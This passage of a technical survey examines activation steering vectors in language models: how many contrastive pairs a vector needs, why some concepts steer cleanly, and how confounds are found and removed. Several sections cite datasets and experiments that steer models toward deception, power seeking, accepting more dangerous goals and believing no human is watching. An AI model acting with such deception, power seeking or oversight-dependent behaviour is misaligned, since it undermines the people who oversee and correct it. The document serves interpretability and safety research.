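| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
| 13 | +3.6% | −9.3% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 34 | +3.4% | −8.4% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Hao and colleagues point out that the best results came with 89 samples for the smaller model and 55 for the larger one, but these sizes beat the next best by only 0.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first five samples. Going from one sample to five reduces the length of the noise only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the damage shrinks much faster than the noise. That fits the earlier finding that small changes to an activation have little effect, while larger ones can disrupt the model. The larger model's remaining loss of about 8% hardly changes after five samples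 and presumably comes from the settled part of the vector, which averaging preserves.

A steering vector for an explanation's level of expertise seems to need a similar number of pairs. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use steering vectors to produce varied answers while training a model. To build the vector, they took correct answers by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one for an expert and for a beginner. A language model then graded the expertise of the steered answers. As the number of pairs increased, the score rose quickly and then flattened out. The paper puts the start of the plateau at 100 to 150 pairs in the plot's caption and at 20 to 50 in the text.

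Both figures apply to unusually clean data. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if both rewrites were correct and the grader scored them far apart on expertise, which makes the pair differences more consistent. They used 200 pairs. Writing those pairs took about as many calls to the larger model as rewriting the answers in a single training step would have, so stopping at 50 would have saved little.

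A third test uses reasoning models that researchers have pruned by deleting some of their parameters to save memory. Pruned models often fail to finish their answers, and *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steers them towards finishing. With 60% of its parameters deleted, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model finished 34.2% of its answers to a set of programming problems. Steering raised this to between 52.9% and 57.6%, whether the vector came from 50 samples per class, 100 or the full set.

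The lowest requirement comes from SteerScope, the test suite by Yang and colleagues. It measures sample efficiency by giving each method 6, 12, 36 or 72 texts, positive and negative combined, and comparing its gain over the unsteered model, as a percentage, with its gain from all 144 texts. Each method kept the steering strength that suited its full data. On Gemma 2 9B, the difference in means kept a relatively large share of its full effect with a few texts. Several trained methods needed more data to approach their full effect, including fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

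Two other tests in the suite allow a rough check. On Gemma 2 9B, the difference in means gained 0.21 points with 24 texts, on a scale from 0 to 2. With all 144 texts, it gained 0.35 on a different set of English prompts, so 24 texts gave about 60% of the full effect. On Gemma 2 2B, the gains were 0.03 and 0.22, so 24 texts gave only about 12%. One possible reason is that steering made the smaller model less fluent even with the full data. The extra noise of a small sample could then push many answers to a fluency grade of 0, which makes the whole score 0.

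A method can also look efficient because its best performance is low, so its performance can't drop much with fewer samples. With 24 texts, A-PSR, the trained method whose strength adapts to each token, gained 0.91 on Gemma 2 9B, more than twice what the difference in means gained with 144. The difference in means is quick and takes little compute, but these results don't show that it is the most effective choice when data is scarce.

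Researchers can also train a steering vector on a single example instead of averaging. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that the results of this method vary widely with the example chosen.

### Why steering can work before the direction settles

At 50 to 100 pairs, many of these vectors would still be some way from their true mean, yet the models' behaviour had almost stopped changing. The reason is that noise adds to the vector without taking anything away from the concept. On average, the part of v that lies along d̄ has the full length of d̄ whatever the number of pairs. With ρ = 24 and lengths measured in units of ‖d̄‖, the vector looks like this:

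| Pairs | Length along the true mean | Length of the noise | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 24 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 222 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

At a fixed steering strength, a vector averaged from 10 pairs pushes the model towards the concept as hard as one averaged from 222 pairs. The 10-pair vector also pushes the model in directions unrelated to the concept. But pushes in random directions usually change the text little unless they are large, as Turner and colleagues found when they added random vectors to GPT-2 XL. So a vector can steer well even when a third or more of its squared length is noise.

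This changes if the researcher rescales every vector to length 1, because noise then takes up part of that fixed length. Even so, a vector at 0.87 pushes along the true mean only 8% less than one at 0.95, and a slightly higher strength makes up the difference. A test with 200 two-choice questions would have trouble detecting so small a loss, because the percentage of matching answers has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

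Noise in the vector grows in proportion to the steering strength, so it becomes a problem at higher strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured how strongly models expressed a trait at strengths from 1 to 10, using vectors built from different numbers of examples. In the plotted case, a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples did best at low strengths. Vectors built from more examples kept improving as the strength rose, and the text broke down only at higher strengths. Using more examples may therefore show little benefit in a test at strength 1 but a clear benefit at strength 5.

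In the same experiments, the mean difference got shorter as examples were added, even though steering improved. This follows from the formula, which gives v a squared length of about ‖d̄‖²(1 + ρ/N). With ρ = 24, the average of 10 pairs is 1.8 times as long as the true mean, and all of the excess is noise, so a long vector from a small sample is not evidence of a strong concept. *What Can We Actually Steer?* concludes that collecting more examples helps more than looking for the most extreme pairs.

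The number of pairs needed therefore depends on what the vector is for. To change a model's output at moderate strength, 50 to 100 varied pairs are a reasonable start, and testing the output will show whether more would help. Studying the direction itself takes more pairs, because noise lowers the cosine similarity between estimated vectors. If two researchers use separate data to estimate the same direction, and each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the true direction, the two estimates will have a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 (0.87²) with each other. The researchers may then wrongly conclude that they have found two different representations.

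### What more samples cannot do

More pairs of the same kind leave a confound at full strength, and a split-half check cannot reveal it, since both halves contain it.

A larger sample also does not make a vector work on new kinds of text. Hao and colleagues wrote 540 questions like those users might ask, some with two options and some open-ended, and steered the two Llama 3 models with vectors from the model-written datasets. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B graded the answers on the target behaviour and on coherence. The vectors had worked on held-out questions from their own datasets, but they made no obvious difference on the new questions. At high strengths they did less damage than vectors from a single pair of descriptions, so averaging had removed noise without producing an effect. Such transfer is possible, since Panickssery and colleagues changed open-ended answers in Llama 2 with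 vectors from multiple-choice questions. Where it fails, samples that resemble the intended use help more than additional samples of the old kind.

Finally, a precise average can still fit individual cases poorly, as it did on the least steerable of Braun's datasets. If the right direction differs from one question to the next, adding another thousand pairs only makes the estimate of the average direction more precise.

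## Which concepts come out cleanly

Steering works well for some concepts and fails for others, even with the same model, layer and number of pairs. Tan and colleagues documented this in 2024, and much later work has tried to explain it.

### Forty behaviours in two models

A dataset on corrigibility, which asks whether the model would accept a new goal no better or worse than its current one, was among the best of the 40. The vector had a similarly large effect on most of its questions. Questions in the weaker datasets often split into two clusters, and in some of these datasets the vector pushed one whole cluster the wrong way. The questions about short-sighted choices split like this. Every dataset had some anti-steerable questions, meaning ones the vector pushed the wrong way, and in several datasets nearly half were anti-steerable.

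The choice of layer does not explain the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used.

The same behaviours also tended to be steerable in both models. Llama 2 7B Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model differ in size, architecture and training data, yet the rankings of datasets by steerability in each model had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

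Steerable behaviours mostly stayed steerable when the prompt changed. The researchers added instructions such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" and applied vectors computed without them. Steerability with and without the added text had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the vectors had a weaker effect on average under the new prompts. The vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. That limits their use, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

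### Why the answer letter matters even in balanced data

Tan and colleagues randomised whether the positive answer was labelled A or B and, for yes/no questions, whether it was "Yes" or "No". Their vectors still worked better for some answers than for others. Steering was more effective in the corrigibility dataset when the positive answer was B, and in a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model when it was A. Steering towards "Yes" was usually easier than steering towards "No".

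They call this steerability bias. It affects how much the vector changes the answer, so correcting the model's preference for one letter, which is present before any steering, does not remove it.

Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the target behaviour, and also adds 1.5 in favour of B over A. The total effect is +2 when B is the positive answer and −1 when A is. The average over a balanced dataset is +0.5, which looks like weak but successful steering, even though half of the questions move the wrong way. The questions also form two clusters, like those in the weaker datasets.

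Balancing the samples cancels a constant difference between the letters, but it cannot make the later layers respond equally to the vector regardless of which letter marks the positive answer. In some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between questions, while in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Researchers can check for unequal responses by averaging the vector's effect separately for each letter.

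### Directional agreement and separability

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations used to compute the steering vector. On their 36 datasets, they tested directional agreement and separability, which is how little the positive and negative activations overlap along the vector.

Directional agreement fell steadily from the most steerable datasets to the least steerable. The last two columns below show the noise ratio and the number of pairs. They are rough estimates because they come from applying the earlier formulas to each group's average.

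| Datasets, ranked by steerability | Directional agreement | Estimated ρ | Estimated pairs for a cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.48 | 3 | 30 |
| 7–12 | 0.42 | 5 | 45 |
| 13–18 | 0.34 | 8 | 75 |
| 19–24 | 0.29 | 11 | 105 |
| 25–30 | 0.26 | 15 | 135 |
| 31–36 | 0.19 | 30 | 280 |

The estimates fit Braun's finding that vectors for steerable behaviours settle with fewer pairs.

Across the 36 datasets, directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with steerability and −0.78 with the share of anti-steerable questions, which ranged from 3% to 50%. Its correlation with separability, which also predicted steering success, was 0.71.

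Part of the 0.76 may come from the length of the vectors. When pair differences disagree, they partly cancel, so the steering vector is shorter and has less effect at strength 1. A typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in Braun's most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. But a short vector should weaken the effect without reversing it, so length does not easily explain why more questions move the wrong way. The correlation of −0.78 is therefore better evidence that agreement matters.

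The nine most steerable datasets cover:

- accepting a neutral change of goals, and accepting a more dangerous one
- power seeking
- interest in science, and interest in music
- opposition to LGBTQ rights
- three kinds of self-awareness, such as knowing that it is a text model

The nine least steerable cover:

- deontology (an ethics of duties and rules) and average utilitarianism (maximising average well-being)
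- Islam
- the belief that abortion should be illegal
- taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory
- short-sightedness
- the belief that no human is watching
- narcissism
- willingness to use physical force for good ends

These lists do not differ in how broad their concepts are. Narcissism and short-sightedness, for example, are about as broad as power seeking. Similar concepts can also rank far apart. Christianity and Hinduism are in the third quarter of the ranking, while Islam is in the last.

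Braun also projected the activations onto directions learned by two linear classifiers, and the positive and negative groups separated completely, even for a behaviour that steers badly. This doesn't show that the model represents such behaviours cleanly along a direction that the average misses, because he fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than samples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Finding out whether such a direction exists would require testing the classifiers on activations they had not seen.

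### Measuring both before steering

Neither measure requires the model to generate any text. With a set of contrastive pairs, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the steering vector v from half of the pairs.
2. For each pair in the other half, take the cosine similarity between its difference and v. The average is the directional agreement.
3. Project every activation in the second half onto v, by computing p = a · v / ‖v‖.
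4. Compare the projections of the positive and negative texts using the discriminability index:

d′ = (mean of p⁺ − mean of p⁻) / √(½(variance of p⁺ + variance of p⁻))

The index d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If the positive projections average 6, the negative ones average 0, and both have a standard deviation of 2, then d′ is 3. If the distributions are bell-shaped, about 7% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the positive average is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and about 31% of each group lies on the wrong side.

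Splitting the pairs matters because a vector separates the texts it was computed from better than it separates new ones. Suppose the positive and negative texts have no systematic difference, and the noise spreads evenly over 200 directions. If we computed the vector from 100 unrelated texts on each side and measured the separation on those same texts, d′ would be about 2. On new texts, it would be near 0.

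The measures can disagree in two ways, which a researcher can tell apart by computing both. First, suppose each pair difference has length 3 along the vector and length 10 in other directions, which vary from pair to pair. Each difference then has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with the vector, but the two groups may barely overlap along it. Second, a topic can shift both texts of a pair equally along the vector. These shifts cancel in the pair differences, but they still spread out each group, which lowers d′.

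As a rough guide, behaviours with directional agreement above 0.4 in Braun and colleagues' setup were among the most steerable third, and those with agreement near 0.2 were among the least steerable. These values do not carry over to other prompt formats, since adding an instruction raised agreement without improving steering. Both measures show how consistent a difference is, but a confound can be as consistent as the concept.

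### The same pattern in newer models

The relationship also holds beyond Llama 2. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets cover personality and attitudes, truthfulness, and safety. Besides directional agreement, they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

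SNR = ‖v‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. If the positive and negative texts are unrelated and the sample is large, this is the inverse of the noise ratio, 1/ρ. With matched pairs it is usually smaller than 1/ρ, because it includes variation between topics that cancels within a pair.

Within each model, steerability had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.63 to 0.82 with directional agreement, where each data point was one dataset at one layer. More elaborate measures of the activations' geometry did no better overall.

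Some layers and datasets are easier to steer than others, which alone could produce such correlations. After adjusting for differences between layers, Bhattarai and Alhanai still found a correlation of 0.74 between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability. Adjusting for differences between datasets instead also gave 0.74, though the rank correlation fell to 0.56. The ratio can therefore also help to choose a layer for a given concept. On the personality datasets, it predicted steerability better than the vector's squared length alone in five of the six models, so length does not fully explain the correlation.

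Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations in which they knew the true concept direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. This mostly follows from the arithmetic of averaging, because a stronger concept raises both the ratio and the match. The simulation gives every concept a single direction, so it cannot show whether a behaviour that scores badly in a real model has a single direction.

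*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*) found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. This does not contradict the findings on directional agreement or d′, because the paper measured the size of the difference between positive and negative examples without dividing it by the spread within each group. It also measured success as the average trait score of the steered answers, which depends partly on how strongly the model shows the trait without steering. The result is a reason not to judge a vector by the raw size of the difference.

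### Traits, styles and famous people

Bas and Novak steered free-form answers instead of choices between two options. They computed each vector from 200 examples in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 graded how strongly the answers showed the target on a scale from 0 to 100. Their comparison with plain prompting of the same model gave these averages:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
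|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering gave mixed results on style rules. It could make the model use double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt at making the model write in capital letters.

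Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. That would favour abstract traits over specific identities. But the order was different in another experiment in the same paper, which varied the steering strength. Stock characters and style rules reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower. Public figures came last in both experiments, which is the only clear match between the two rankings.

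The samples may also be part of the problem. The 200 examples for each behaviour combine only five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions, so the average can keep quirks of those few prompts. Steering also damaged the answers. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0 and their coherence was 49.3, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting.

Such disagreements between studies are hard to settle because most steering methods use their own datasets for training and evaluation (*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, 2024). Testing hundreds of concepts with one procedure makes it easier to compare kinds of concept.

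### A test with 512 concepts

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports the largest such comparison. It uses an existing benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, love of a particular place, personas, expertise in an academic field, and moods.

To build a vector for the fear of marriage, the researchers ask the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and the other half do not. They then look for a direction that distinguishes the two groups.

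Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. Earlier work on the benchmark took all its activations from the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried each of the four tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same prompts and method. The table shows the percentage of concepts they steered successfully with each token.

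| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

For the last row, the researchers chose a token separately for each layer. Attention gives each token weights that determine how much information it takes from every earlier token. For each of the four candidate tokens, the researchers added up its weights on the words of the instruction in each prompt and kept the highest total across all prompts. They then used the activations of the candidate with the largest such total for that layer. They reasoned that a token that takes a lot of information from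 the instruction is likely to carry the concept.

Much of the gain comes from avoiding a bad token. Picking the best single token for each class with hindsight would give an average of 73.5%, close to the 78.2% from attention. Attention makes this choice without testing every candidate, and it helps most for experts, where it beats the best single token by 24 points.

Choosing tokens by attention raised the steering success rate from 49.3% to 78.2%. To reach about 95%, Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels of the prompts. An instruction to fear snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" They therefore labelled each prompt containing an instruction with the chosen token's total attention to that instruction, rather than with 1.

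The researchers got these results with a Recursive Feature Machine, not a difference in means. They train the machine as a predictor, then extract the direction that most affects its predictions. They report that the choice of token mattered in a similar way for four other methods, including the difference in means. But the new labels only work with methods that learn to predict a label, so a plain average cannot use them. The nearest equivalent for an average would be to give more weight to the positive texts in which the chosen token attends more to the instruction.

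### Do abstract concepts do better?

In the benchmark, most of the apparent advantage of moods over narrower concepts such as fears and places came from the choice of token used for the activations. With activations from the closing marker, steering succeeded for 99% of moods but only 10% of fears and 20% of places. With the same model and prompts but activations from the opening marker, that gap disappears, and moods do slightly worse than fears and places.

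Some of the advantage for moods may be real. With attention-selected tokens, moods still lead the next class by about 20 points. They also succeed more than 70% of the time with any of the four tokens, while every other class falls below 25% with at least one of them. A mood affects nearly anything a person might say about a general statement, but a fear of marriage affects only some answers. Moods may be easier to capture because they show in almost every sample. If so, a concrete feature that appeared as often would also be easier to capture.

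The benchmark also weakens the claim that steering cannot bring out specific knowledge. Places and academic fields both require such knowledge, yet steering succeeded for nearly 80% of each once attention was used to choose the tokens. Part of the difference may be that Davarmanesh and colleagues steered nearly every layer, each with its own vector, while Bas and Novak steered only one.

The classes also differ in which layers carry the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens' attention to the instruction was highest in roughly layers 5 to 20. Fears, places and moods followed similar patterns across the layers, while experts and personas varied more from concept to concept. A single fixed layer may therefore suit moods better than personas.

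Across these studies, a concept's abstractness alone predicts little about how well it steers. Power seeking steers well and narcissism badly, and double spacing steers better than capital letters. How consistently the samples express the concept at the chosen token is a better predictor, and researchers can measure it before steering.

### Two explanations for failure

When directional agreement is low and steering fails, Braun and colleagues see two plausible explanations. The model may have no single direction for the concept, in which case the researcher needs a more flexible method than adding a fixed vector. Or the direction may exist but not show up in the chosen samples or tokens, in which case choosing better ones may be enough.

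In Braun's thesis, steering failed on the same datasets with all seven prompt types, which favours the view that there is no single direction. Sampling noise is an unlikely cause, because 250 pairs gave a fairly precise estimate of the average even for the least steerable group. The agreement between Llama and Qwen in Tan and colleagues' results might also suggest that some behaviours are inherently hard to represent as a direction.

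But both models and all seven prompt types used questions from the same datasets. If the questions about average utilitarianism don't evoke a consistent idea of it, steering should fail in all of these tests. Crowdworkers had agreed with most of the labels, so gross labelling errors are unlikely, but a correctly labelled question can still be a poor prompt for the concept. Tan and colleagues leave open whether small or low-quality datasets caused the failures. They also suggest that some datasets may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately.

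The benchmark of 512 concepts gives more direct evidence that bad choices can cause failure. For fears, changing only the token raised the success rate from about 10% to about 75%, so the model must already have represented most of these fears in a usable way. This does not prove that each fear has a single direction across the whole model, because the researchers used a separate vector in each layer.

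The evidence favours different explanations for different concepts:

- **Fears and places.** The choice of token was the main problem.
- **Days of the week.** Their circular arrangement rules out a single direction for "one day later", however good the samples are.
- **Short-sightedness.** The questions form two clusters, which is the pattern that a bias towards one answer letter would produce. Testing the letters separately should come before any conclusion about the concept.
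- **Public figures.** Steering did badly with one layer and five prompts per side, but personas did much better in the larger benchmark. This suggests a problem with the method, although the two studies used different lists of people and characters.
- **Average utilitarianism, narcissism and the use of force for good ends.** The evidence does not decide between the explanations, because nobody in these studies rebuilt the vectors from newly written questions.

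For a concept in the last group, a researcher can first try other tokens and newly written samples. If agreement stays low, they can then compute a separate vector for each topic and compare them. If two vectors estimate the same direction from n pairs each, their cosine similarity should be about 1/(1 + ρ/n), where ρ is the noise ratio within a topic. With ρ = 24 and 50 pairs per topic, that is about 0.68. A much lower value would mean that the shift from negative to positive texts points in different directions for different topics, while a value near 0.68 would mean that the topics share a direction and the failure has another cause.

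## Finding and removing confounds

A steering vector can converge quickly, separate its samples well and change the model's output, and still contain a confound. Averaging more samples cannot remove the confound, so the researcher has to correct the samples or the vector.

### The limit a confound sets

In the decomposition used earlier, the average approaches c + k, the concept plus the confound. If the two are perpendicular and the noise spreads over many directions, the vector's cosine similarity with the concept is

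cos(v, c) ≈ ‖c‖ / √(‖c‖² + ‖k‖² + V/N)

Adding pairs shrinks only V/N. If the confound vector is as long as the concept vector, the cosine similarity approaches but does not exceed 1/√2 (about 0.71), however many pairs the researcher collects. The table assumes a noise variance V of 24 times ‖c‖².

| Pairs | No confound | Confound half as long | Equally long | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
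| 10 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 |

A confound makes the vector look more reliable because it lowers the noise ratio ρ. In the table's example, an equally long confound cuts ρ from 24 to 12. With 100 pairs, vectors from two halves of the data would agree at 0.81 instead of 0.68. The vector would also converge faster in Braun's test.

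### An age vector that also changed gender

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) give a visible example in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*. They steer image generators that use a text encoder to turn each token of the prompt into a vector, then draw a picture from those vectors. To make a person look older, they compute the difference in means between "old" and "young" prompts inside the encoder and add it to the vectors of chosen words.

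When the samples contrasted prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man", the age vector changed the person's gender as well as their age. The old people in the samples were mostly men, so the average contained both differences.

The strength of such a confound depends on how much its frequency differs between the two groups. If 80% of the old people and 30% of the young people are men, the average keeps half of the full difference between men and women. If the full gender difference is twice as long as the age difference, the half that remains is as long as the age difference, and the limit of 0.71 applies. Gender cancels out if the share of men is the same in both groups, even if it is 80%.

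Ekin and Gandelsman made two changes. They had a language model write balanced pairs, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and averaged only over the tokens that express the concept, here "young" and "old". In their example images, the new vector changes age with much less effect on gender. The comparison combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

Rebalancing takes little work if a language model can write the new samples, but the researcher has to know which feature to balance. For example, in pairs balanced for gender, the old people may still wear more formal clothes than the young ones.

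### A planted topic

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures the damage from a known confound. The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the instructions into five topics by clustering their activations. They then built two sample sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

They computed a centred mean from each set, which is the target concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts in the data. They also tried two corrections on the skewed samples. The first removed the topic direction, which they knew because they had planted it. The second was their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, which doesn't use topic labels.

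| Samples | Vector | AxBench score (0 to 2) | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | Centred mean | 0.565 | – |
| Skewed | Centred mean | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Skewed | Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Skewed | Centred mean, topic direction removed | 0.583 | 0 |

The skew cut the centred mean's score by 46%. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic, which means that the topic made up 72% of the vector's squared length, so its cosine similarity with any concept perpendicular to the topic could be at most 0.53.

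To remove a known direction u of length 1, the researchers subtract the part of the vector that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Subtracting the topic component brought the score back to the level of the natural mix, which is strong evidence that this component caused the loss. The subtraction takes almost no computation, but it needs labelled texts to compute u. It also assumes that the confound lies along one direction and that the concept does not lie along the same one. If the concept has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with u, the subtraction also removes a quarter of the concept's squared length.

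Contrastive Covariance Steering recovered most of the loss without being given the topic. It scored 12% lower with skewed samples than with the natural mix.

### How Contrastive Covariance Steering works

The method uses samples of other concepts to learn which directions are unlikely to be specific to the target:

1. Collect texts for the target concept and for several other concepts, and average each text's activations over its tokens.
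2. Compute the mean for each concept, then the mean of those means, called the grand mean. Subtract the grand mean from every activation. The target's own mean, after this subtraction, is δ.
3. For each concept, compute a scatter matrix S, the average of hhᵀ over its centred activations h. For any direction w of length 1, wᵀSw is the average squared distance of that concept's texts from the grand mean along w.
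4. Subtract the other concepts' average scatter S̄ from the target's, multiplied by a weight r: A = S_target − rS̄.
5. Find the k perpendicular directions along which A is largest (its leading eigenvectors), and keep only the part of δ that lies within them.

When the texts for many concepts touch on the same topic, S̄ is large along that topic's direction. Step 4 then makes A small or negative along that direction, and step 5 removes most of that direction from the vector.

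Take a toy model in which activations have two numbers, one for the concept and one for the topic. The centred mean is δ = (2, 2), so the confound is as long as the concept and the cosine similarity with the concept is 0.71. The target's own texts vary independently around this mean, with variances of 1 and 2. The other concepts' texts cover many topics, so their average squared distance from the grand mean is 1 along the concept and 9 along the topic. The matrices are then

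S_target = [[5, 4], [4, 6]] and S̄ = [[1, 0], [0, 9]]

If the researcher keeps one direction, the cosine similarity with the concept rises to 0.91 with r = 1 and to 0.99 with r = 3.

This works because the other concepts' texts vary along the topic direction. If a confound appears only in the target's texts, the method treats it as part of the target. For example, if all the fantasy samples, and no others, are in archaic English, the archaic English will stay in the fantasy vector. The researcher should therefore choose other concepts whose texts also contain the suspected confounds. If one of these concepts is too close to the target, though, the method may remove part of the target itself.

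Five to ten other concepts give most of the benefit. In a test on 20 AxBench concepts, the average score was 0.811 with 10 others and 0.814 with 20, and it declined with 50. Each concept needs enough samples for a usable scatter matrix, so the method better suits a researcher with an existing labelled collection than one with a few dozen pairs for a single concept.

### Results beyond the planted topic

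The paper tests the method on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and on four benchmarks. It beat all six other steering methods in all twelve combinations. The results for Gemma 2 9B are typical:

| Method | AxBench (0 to 2) | Personality (0 to 100) | Emotion (0 to 100) | TruthfulQA (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
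| Difference in means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

The new method led on three of the four benchmarks. On AxBench, which tests varied concepts, its purer vectors narrowed the gap to prompting, but prompting still led in all three models.

Some of the gain comes from tuning, because the researchers chose k and r separately for each concept, while an ordinary difference in means has no such settings. With the same k and r for every concept, the AxBench score in Gemma was 0.70, still well above 0.48. Most of the improvement comes from the projection in step 5, which raised the AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 when applied to an ordinary difference in means. The ranking does not depend on the language model that graded the answers, because 23 human raters put the five conditions they compared in the same order.

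The benefit of the correction lasted through long conversations. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B for 20 turns on five concepts and measured the share of replies that expressed the concept and were reasonably fluent. That share fell from 93% to 80% with the corrected vector, from 91% to 71% with an instruction in the system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the difference in means, where the replies became repetitive loops.

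### Amplifying the features that separate the samples

If a sparse autoencoder already exists for the model, its features offer another way to clean up a vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, score every feature by how well its strength separates the positive samples from the negative ones:

s = |mean in positive samples − mean in negative samples| / (variance in positive samples + variance in negative samples)

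They multiply the k highest-scoring features by a factor m between 10 and 100, leave the rest unchanged, rebuild the activations and compute the difference in means as usual. Because a rebuilt activation is a sum of features, the result is

v′ = v + (m − 1)v_top

where v_top is the part of the original vector that the chosen features carry. The method is called denoising, but it removes nothing. It enlarges the chosen features until the rest matter little by comparison.

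The researchers measured the rise in the share of answers that showed the target behaviour. Each entry compares the ordinary difference in means with the denoised version:

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 → 24 points | 0 → 2 points |
| Corrigibility | 28 → 30 | 6 → 8 |
| Short-sightedness | 12 → 18 | 10 → 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 → 44 | 12 → 12 |
| Political speech | 20 → 36 | 16 → 16 |
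| Twitter sentiment | −2 → 2 | 10 → 8 |

Each concept had 50 test questions, so one question is worth two percentage points. Political speech in Llama improved by eight questions, and the other gains were between one and three questions. For Llama, the researchers also searched 35 combinations of k and m, two parameters the ordinary average doesn't have, so some of the smaller gains may come from that search.

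This method does little to remove a strong confound, because it gives a high score to any feature that differs reliably between the two sides, including a consistent confound. If every positive text is longer than its negative partner, the method will also amplify a feature for length. A researcher could read the descriptions of the chosen features and leave out the unwanted ones, although autoencoder features do not always match a single concept.

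The method needs an autoencoder trained for the particular model and layer, and a search for k, m and the steering strength. It assumes that the concept's features vary less within each group than the unwanted features do.

### Splitting a vector into its components

Steering Vector Dissection is the method with which Hiramatsu and colleagues split the medical vector into four components. It has five steps:

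1. Run the model on 8,192 medical questions with answers and 8,192 general instructions with replies, and record the activation at every reply token. Set a fifth of the texts aside for validation.
2. Match each medical activation with the most similar general one in the same batch, and subtract.
3. Train an autoencoder with only 16 directions to rebuild these differences, using about four directions for each. The weights cannot be negative and there is no constant term, so each difference becomes a sum of a few directions.
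4. Steer with each direction on ten general instructions, and have a language model describe how the answers change.
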